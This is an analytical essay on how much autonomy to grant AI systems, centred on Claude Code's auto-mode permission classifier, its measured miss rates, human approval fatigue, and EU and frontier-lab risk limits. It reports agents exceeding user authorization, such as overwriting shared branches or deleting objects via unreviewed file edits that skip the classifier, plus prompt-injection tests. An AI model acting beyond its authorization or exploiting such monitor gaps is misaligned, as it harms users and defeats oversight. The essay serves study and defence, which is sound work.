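The other defense is to cap the harm that any accepted case can do. A bank might let its assistant grant up to 200 refunds a day on its own, each of up to £40. An adversary who gets a high confidence score every time can then take at most £8,000 a day. The bank doesn't need to know how the attack works or list the changes an attacker could make. This is a large advantage for systems that read text, because an attacker can rewrite a whole message, and no small limit ε covers the possible changes. Permission classifiers in coding agents face the same problem when the text they classify comes from strangers.

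Caps also have drawbacks. They send large claims to people for review even when the claims are plainly genuine, and an adversary can split one large fraud into many small ones unless the daily total is also capped. Some harms have no natural upper limit, such as a leaked medical record or a tumour that the system wrongly reports as absent.

A cap protects better when an operator can limit or reverse the damage, because it still holds against new attacks. Confidence then sorts the ordinary cases below the cap. For a system that reads medical scans, where one accepted error can be fatal, a worst-case risk-coverage curve is better, even though people would still have to read most of the scans with current methods.

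## Approval settings in coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Users can choose how much it does without approval, and Anthropic and outside researchers have published error rates for some of these settings. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most edits and commands, and each prompt is a deferral. In bypass mode, it skips nearly all checks, so coverage is close to 100%. Auto mode falls between the two: a classifier, rather than the user, decides which actions go ahead.

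Anthropic introduced the classifier as a preview on 24 March and opened it to all users on 10 July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). From 14 August, new sessions on several subscription plans started in auto mode. Newer versions start in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation (*Permission modes*).

### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes that an action can take:

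1. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead. So do commands that match a narrow rule the user has written.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the developer can inspect them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier is a second language model that works in two stages. Stage one answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, stage two reviews the same material, reasons at length, and either confirms the block or lets the action through. Actions that pass stage one never reach stage two, so stage two can only remove blocks, which reduces needless blocks but adds misses.

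Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the classifier and keeps an attacker's text away from it. But if the agent uses a job number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another way. Auto mode returns the decision to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, so a needless block usually leads to a retry without interrupting the user.

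### Two measured settings

Anthropic measured needless blocks on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, which employees had refused at the time or flagged afterwards. Stage one alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Both stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones.

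Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 10,000 actions, stage one alone would block about 849 harmless actions and miss 0.7 of the ten dangerous ones, on average. Both stages together would block 40 harmless actions and miss 1.7 dangerous ones. The second stage avoids about 780 needless blocks for each extra miss, so under the cost rule it is worth having unless a miss is more than 780 times as bad as a needless block. If one action in 100 were dangerous, the break-even ratio would be 77.

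Losing a production database is probably worse than 780 retries, so a team working on one might prefer stage one alone. But with 8.5% of harmless actions blocked, a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%. The stricter setting would bring back many of the prompts that auto mode is meant to remove.

The second stage makes the classifier more permissive, but its reasoning about flagged actions also appears to have improved the trade-off between blocking harmless actions and missing dangerous ones. Discriminability (d′) is 2.9 for stage one alone and 3.6 for both stages together. If the normal-curve assumptions behind d′ hold, loosening stage one until it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions would have made it miss about 41% of dangerous ones, whereas both stages together miss 17% at that rate.

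These estimates are uncertain because the set has only 52 dangerous actions. A rate of 17% fits 9 misses out of 52, with an exact 95% binomial interval of 8% to 30%, or 0.8 to 3.0 expected misses per ten dangerous actions. The 6.6% figure doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52 (three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%), so it may be an average over repeated runs. Either way, the difference between the two settings comes from only five or six actions. The set also contains only actions that somebody noticed, so it provides no evidence about mistakes that employees overlooked.

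Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, an agent asked to clean up a proposed code change might overwrite the history of a shared branch. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

### How people answer the prompts

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one action in 1,000 were dangerous. Anthropic contrasts it with the 39% rejection rate for plans, the longer proposals that the agent presents before starting work. That shows people read plans, although they may reject one because they want a different design.

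The ways people avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half the users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything.

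A high approval rate is a poor reason to give an agent more autonomy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses a practitioner's proposal to give an agent more authority over a type of action once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged, and notes that no measurement supports that cutoff. Claude Code's overall approval rate is above 95%, and would be even if nobody read the prompts. The book advises comparing the approval rate with how often people later undo approved actions. If both are rising, the agent should not get more authority.

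Anthropic also ran a controlled study of how well people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

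The company also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other counts follow from those figures:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. As in the wildlife experiment, people did worse on the cases that the system got wrong, which raises team risk. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), only half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

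Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands over time, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

This result has several limitations. The testers had none of their own work at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting their own databases, though knowing they were under evaluation may have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which made the test easier for a classifier that struggles mainly when it is unclear whether the user gave permission. A gate that blocks everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands, so the catch rate is hard to judge without knowing how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same sessions. The published results don't include that number.

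Anthropic also ran the study on its own product and has a commercial interest in the outcome. Vorwerck (2026) reports in a company article, *Running auto mode in production*, that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the earlier default. Even so, developers four times as vigilant as the testers would still have let 46% of the commands through, compared with 11% for the classifier.

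The study compares the classifier with a typical reviewer, but some people are much more careful. Anthropic itself calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who checks every action carefully, and advises against using it in place of careful review on high-stakes infrastructure.

Evidence from real use points the same way but is weaker. Anthropic had a language model grade sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But people choose the mode to suit the work. One of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed approves each step by hand when he works on production systems, and another does so before the agent's review of a colleague's code goes out. If riskier work tends to happen in manual sessions, those sessions would contain more serious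 harm even if people were the better reviewers.

### Tasks with unclear permission

Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) independently tested auto mode on tasks where the user's goal is clear but the limits of their permission are not. They wrote 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete branches. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how much the action could affect, and whether it involved production systems. For each request, they listed what the agent was allowed to change and what it had to leave alone. The agent took 253 actions that changed something.

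The classifier and the rules around it let 81.0% of the unauthorized actions through, with a 95% interval from 73.8% to 87.4%. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

| Route | Unauthorized actions | Let through | Authorized actions | Needlessly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| Project file edits, which skip it | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
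| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

Nearly half of the misses came from file edits. In these simulated environments, project files recorded which jobs and stored objects existed. If the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it edited the file instead. No check applied to these edits, although the agent wasn't trying to evade the classifier. On the task of deleting stored files, 92.9% of unauthorized actions got through.

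Among the actions it did see, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the unauthorized ones and 31.9% of the authorized ones, so blocking 30% of actions at random would have worked about as well. A stricter threshold would not help, because the classifier can't tell the two groups apart. For example, needless blocks rose from 9.2% on development systems to 34.8% on production systems, yet 74.7% of the unauthorized actions on production systems still got through.

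Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier judges how broad an action looks without checking whether the target belongs to the user. It rarely flagged a command that deleted a single branch belonging to someone else, but it applied more scrutiny to commands that deleted several branches at once. Checking ownership would require information about the environment, which the designers deliberately withhold from the classifier.

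The benchmark is limited by its use of simulated tools, one agent model and one run per request. The agent often retried blocked commands one at a time, which inflates the count of needless blocks. A language model judged the actions, but a human who labelled 50 of them agreed with it on 44. Switching the six disputed labels changes the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

### Why the miss rates differ so much

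Published miss rates for this classifier range from about 6% to 81%:

| Test | Dangerous actions tested | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | not given | 7% |
| Planted commands in the tester study (Anthropic) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real actions beyond the user's wishes (Anthropic) | 52 | 17% |
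| Tasks with ambiguous permission (Ji and colleagues) | 142 | 81% |

The comparison is rough because the tests cover different versions of the classifier, but the miss rate tends to rise as the danger depends less on the command itself and more on what the user meant to allow. Sending a password to an unknown website is wrong in almost any session, but the same command to delete a branch is fine if the branch is the user's and harmful if it belongs to a colleague.

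The 17% and 81% miss rates can therefore both be right for the actions tested, but a particular team's miss rate depends on what its dangerous actions are like. If a tenth of them resemble those in the benchmark and the rest resemble Anthropic's 52 cases, the miss rate is about 23%. If half do, it is 49%. With ten dangerous actions in 10,000, that is 2.3 or 4.9 misses instead of 1.7. A team that manages its servers through configuration files should expect a miss rate closer to the benchmark's than a team that writes a phone app. In both sources, the weak spot is deciding whether the user's consent covers a specific action.

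Since April, Anthropic has moved the classifier to a newer model by default and made it block the agent from deleting lasting resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name, which would cover some of the benchmark's cases. After Apollo's attacks, Anthropic also gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, and it caught about half of those it had previously missed. But Anthropic's documentation still lists edits inside the working directory as approved without review, apart from certain protected files, so the agent can still make the kind of edits that led to nearly half of the benchmark's misses.

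Coding agents also face deliberate attacks through web pages and files. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with no checks, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance, and the classifier had little left to block. An approval gate's effect is clearer in the same test's results for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where an automatic reviewer cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

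Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model. Even if the 72 attacks are a fair sample, none of them working is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a security disaster for coding agents that year, welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation. He gave the example of a malicious software package whose instructions the agent might follow.

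### Who can change the setting

Anthropic sets the classifier's balance between needless blocks and misses. Users can't run only stage one or change how many blocks bring the prompts back. They can add rules for particular actions. Recent versions also let them run the classifier on a different model, but the published error rates may then no longer apply.

Users can switch modes at any time by pressing two keys and choose the mode in which new sessions start. They can also write a rule that always triggers an approval prompt, for instance before the agent sends code to a shared repository. The rule matches the text of the command, so it misses the same command written differently. Users can override many blocks by approving the action in the conversation. The approval must name the specific danger, such as the branch whose history the agent will overwrite, and it normally covers one action.

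Users can also tighten the limits in conversation. If a user tells the agent not to publish anything, the classifier blocks matching actions until the user lifts the restriction. But the agent shortens long conversations to save space, and the restriction can be lost if the message that stated it is removed. Anthropic recommends that anyone who needs a guarantee write a deny rule.

Administrators can set the starting mode for a whole organization or turn auto mode off. Organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, start in Manual mode by default. A software project's files can't turn on auto mode or change the classifier's rules, because otherwise a downloaded project could grant itself permission.

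Anthropic distinguishes an organization's "soft" denials, which are defaults that any user can override with their own exceptions, from "hard" denials, which those exceptions can't override. An administrator who wants to rule out an action completely can add a deny rule to the centrally managed settings, and the rule blocks the action before it reaches the classifier. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) similarly distinguishes standards in a project's instructions, which only record an intention, from standards in managed settings, which users can't remove.

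## Who chooses the operating point

Anthropic openly divides control of Claude Code's settings among itself, administrators and users. In other systems the division is less open, and the people who choose the operating point may not be the ones harmed by the system's mistakes.

The cost rule shows how much this can matter. Suppose everyone agrees that an error is as bad as 20 referrals, so the system should act alone only on cases where its error probability is below 5%. If the company that picks the threshold pays for all the referrals but bears only a fifth of the harm from errors, an error is only as bad for the company as four referrals, and the best cut-off for it is 25%. For System B, the invented system with the steep curve, coverage would rise from 51% to at least 90%, and undetected mistakes would rise from about 30 in 10,000 cases to at least 360. This would happen even if the company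 were honest and judged the harm correctly.

### Five candidates

The developer has the most data. Anthropic, for example, could compare the two stages of its classifier on 10,000 real actions, which no single customer could do. The developer is also the only one who can improve the curve rather than just pick a point on it. But it profits from autonomy, because a tool that interrupts less is easier to sell. It also can't tell whether a customer is working on a hobby project or a hospital database.

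The customer knows what is at stake. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from an agent's capability. It names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. On this view, even a very capable agent can run at a level where a person approves each important step. However, busy customers often keep the default setting, which leaves the decision to the developer.

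The people exposed to the errors have the strongest moral claim to a say in the operating point, since patients, not the hospital's software supplier, live with a missed tumour. They are also the hardest to consult, because nobody knows in advance whose scan the system will misread, and because long queues for a radiologist can harm patients, which gives them an interest in high coverage too. A hospital could still ask a panel of patients how much extra waiting they would accept to prevent one missed tumour.

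A regulator can bind every company at once, so a cautious company doesn't lose customers to a reckless one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that in aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. But regulators work slowly and use coarse categories. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which doesn't measure the model's errors or deferrals. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against relying on training compute alone. It finds thresholds based on risk evaluations and observed harm more promising, but notes that developers may not know what happens downstream, especially when they release a model openly.

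The system is the only candidate for choosing the operating point that sees every case before anyone acts on it. Learning to defer already gives it part of the decision, and a language model could also weigh the stakes of each request. But whatever leads a system to a wrong answer can also make it confident in that answer, and an attacker who raises its confidence also makes it handle more cases without referring them. Moon's small models barely responded when the stated penalty for errors changed. Even a perfectly calibrated system would need someone to tell it how bad an error is compared with a referral.

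### The argument from inductive risk

Handing the choice to a statistician would not avoid the question of values, according to an argument in the philosophy of science. Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, reasoned as follows:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
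2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, and that is an ethical question.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. People rightly demand more evidence about the drug than about the buckles. Rudner argued that the judgement about how much evidence to demand enters a statistical test through the choice of significance level.

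Setting the tolerance δ for certifying a threshold involves the same choice. A smaller δ lets fewer unsafe thresholds pass but also rejects more safe ones. In the earlier example with 300 accepted cases and a 5% limit, a threshold with a true risk of 4% has a 24% chance of passing when δ is 10%, and about a 4% chance when δ is 1%. The binomial formula can be used to calculate the effects of each δ, but not to decide whether needless referrals or unsafe approvals matter more.

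Rudner's argument applies most directly to δ, because δ sets how much evidence is enough. Choosing the risk limit α would require a value judgement even without uncertainty. A hospital with a million labelled scans might know almost exactly that its system errs on 4% of the scans it keeps, but would still have to decide whether 4% is acceptable.

Douglas (2000) argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that such judgements also enter before the final test, when scientists choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed dioxin to rats and counted liver tumours. A pathologist re-examined the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven others did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and each count was different. The seven pathologists settled their disagreements by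 majority vote, and the new count led the state of Maine to relax its rules. Calling every doubtful growth harmless rather than cancerous raises the risk to public health and lowers the risk of needless regulation.

Labels in a calibration set raise the same problem. Suppose 300 accepted cases include eight clear errors and four answers that experts dispute. The setting passes a 5% limit at δ = 10% if the labeller counts the disputed answers as right, but fails if they count as wrong, which brings the total to 12 errors. Whoever writes the labelling guide therefore influences the operating point, probably without realising it.

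### Jeffrey's objection

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's first step, that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. In his example, a sample from a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A physician wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a veterinarian wants to give it to a monkey. The same evidence may be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so no single verdict on the batch suits both. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should instead report a probability and let the physician and the veterinarian each decide.

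A developer who publishes a risk-coverage curve with a simultaneous confidence band is roughly following this advice. The developer can also let readers choose δ by publishing a p-value for every combination of threshold and risk limit.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, so the same judgement is needed for that hypothesis. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted that his account doesn't resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks don't give a probability for Maxwell's equations.

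Later authors defended Rudner's conclusion on other grounds. Douglas argued that people treat a scientist's statement as authoritative, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of a mistake. She added that the public can't weigh the risks taken in methods and data if it isn't told about them. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* concluded that science advisers have to make value judgements for practical reasons, partly because public decisions differ from private ones. *Reply to MacGillivray* argues that a more cautious statement is less likely to be wrong but also less informative. For example, a 90% band on joint risk from 1,000 cases adds 3.4 percentage points to the measured risk. A 99.9% band adds 5.9, so no setting could meet a 5% limit under it, even with no errors in the sample.

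Another objection to Rudner is that ethical values are needed only for deciding what to do, not for deciding what to believe. This may exempt theoretical physics from his argument, but certifying a threshold is a decision about what to do, because the system then starts handling cases alone.

Jeffrey was right that the people who measure the risk don't have to choose the limit. But even if they only report probabilities, they still make value judgements when they choose the labels, the loss and the test cases. They can publish those choices with the curve, so that someone with different values can redo the calculation.

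### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people for credit or screen job applicants. *Article 9* of the Act requires that the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". It sets no numerical limit and does not specify who judges. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, has to run the risk-management process, so in practice it judges first. Article 9 also requires testing against metrics and probability thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand, which resembles fixing a risk limit in advance.

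Article 14 requires human oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to over-relying on it, override its output and stop it. The article sets no maximum coverage, so the provider and the customer still have to decide how many cases a person reviews.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and protection against attacks, including adversarial inputs. Providers must state accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. An accuracy figure can mislead if it is given without its coverage. At 67% coverage, System B is right on 98% of the cases it keeps, but a customer who runs it at 90% coverage would get 96% accuracy.

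None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, as the law firm Cooley reports in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and hiring. For AI built into products such as lifts and toys, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

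Legal scholars have long criticized the word "acceptable". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the test in the original proposal unworkable and argued for cost–benefit considerations, guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected. The final Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible". Read literally, this would allow no autonomy for a system that can defer, because sending every case to a person is always technically feasible.

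*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* instead connects acceptable risk to the safety-regulation principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". In British practice, an operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of a further reduction is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This amounts to the cost rule with an extra weight on safety, which a regulator would still have to choose. If an error is as bad as 20 referrals and the extra weight is a factor of three, the system should act alone only when its error probability is below about 1.7%, instead of 5%.

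### Limits that frontier developers set for themselves

Companies mostly write their own limits for the most capable general-purpose models, in documents called frontier safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found a median score of 18%.

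The frameworks did worst on the questions that matter for an operating point. No company documented how it had set its risk tolerance (the most risk it will accept), and almost none had sought outside guidance or public input. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not specify what probability of such harm it would accept, which leaves the limit incomplete. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

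Some frameworks also tied their limits to those of competitors. Anthropic's framework allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had developed similar capabilities without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. That reasoning can be correct for an individual company, but if every company follows it, the least careful one effectively sets the limit for all of them.

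The scores describe published documents as they stood in 2025. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that actual practice may differ and that scoring involves judgement. A company can also defend a vague framework, because nobody yet knows how to estimate the probability of some of these harms, and a precise number might be made up. But even without new science, it could publish how it chose its risk tolerance and whom it asked.

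Another gap, according to Ziosi and colleagues, is that the frameworks mostly accept or reject risks one at a time. If a company accepted five independent risks with a 1% chance each, the chance of at least one happening would be 4.9%. The researchers consider it unresolved how to add up risks as different as cyberattacks and lost privacy, or whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model.

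*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that industry can't be left to set risk tolerances alone. It cites a survey of AI experts in which between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. The survey doesn't settle which third party should choose or where that party would get the data.

### Tiered access and a cancelled release

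OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra, reported in September 2026, illustrate how much discretion developers have. According to Axios in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI announced that the model had crossed the "Critical" cyber-risk threshold in the company's own framework and that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. The publicly released version refuses advanced cyber requests.

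A developer can give groups different access while weighing the harms the same way for each. Suppose that helping one attacker is 1,000 times as bad as refusing one honest user. The model should then answer a request only if the chance that it comes from an attacker is below about 0.1%. If one in 100 anonymous people asking for a working exploit is an attacker, the model should refuse them, but it should answer the same request from vetted security engineers if only one in 10,000 of them is an attacker.

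Deciding who belongs to which group is the difficult part. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that company frameworks and laws mostly tell developers what to do as capabilities grow, and barely address who may then use those capabilities. OpenAI's framework is a partial exception, since Stelling and colleagues found that it lists access for vetted users among its safeguards. But OpenAI also does the vetting, so a small hospital's security team could be left with the weaker version while attackers get tools similar to the stronger one elsewhere.

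The second decision was to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. In effect, OpenAI rejected every operating point available for a public release. This is evidence against the view that a developer will always choose more autonomy when that is profitable. But outsiders haven't seen the test results or the limit the model failed to meet, so they can't predict what OpenAI would do with a slightly better model.

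Cancelling a public release also does not settle how the company uses the model internally. Ziosi and colleagues write that developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that far less is known about how they make those decisions than about public releases.

### Dividing the work among three parties

No single party has the data, the knowledge of the stakes and the independence to choose the operating point alone. The developer could publish the curve with its labels and test cases, and someone who answers to the people at risk, such as a regulator or a hospital board with patient members, could set the limits. Jeffrey's separation of evidence from decision supports dividing these two roles. Because the developer has an interest in a flattering curve, an independent auditor could then check it on cases the developer has never seen.

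This arrangement can fail if the developer chooses what to measure. MultiRisk's budgets, for example, count refusals but not the harmful answers that get through. Likewise, a regulator's limit on only the miss rate of Claude Code's classifier would not cover file edits that never reach the classifier. The party that sets the limits should therefore also define the harm and the full set of cases to include.

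The choice of test set can matter as much as the choice of limit. With a 20% limit on missed actions, the same classifier would have passed on Anthropic's examples and failed on Ji and colleagues' tasks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the argument from inductive risk to conclusions drawn from benchmarks. Its example is a challenge to predict people's life outcomes, in which scores were low. If researchers wrongly conclude that life outcomes are hard to predict, governments may miss useful policies, and if they wrongly conclude that life outcomes are easy to predict, people may be harmed by algorithms that don't work. An auditor who draws new cases from the customer's own work has less need to generalize from a benchmark.

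The auditor also needs to be independent of the company it checks. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined committed the company to not interfering with external evaluators' findings. If the developer pays the auditor, supplies the cases and can edit the report, the audit adds little. Audits also have to be repeated as the product changes, because a new model version can move the curve within weeks, long before a regulator revises a limit.

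Where the risk-coverage curve is flat, a small change in the risk limit can greatly change how many cases the system refers, so whoever sets the limit should see the number of referrals at each candidate limit as well as the error rates.

Even a sound limit usually leaves a range of permitted settings, and the default determines which one most customers use. Anthropic has moved new Claude Code sessions to auto mode, and a limit that allowed both the old and new defaults would not have affected that change. A regulator or hospital that cares about the level of autonomy within the permitted range has to set the default as well as the maximum, or require each customer to choose explicitly before the system acts alone.
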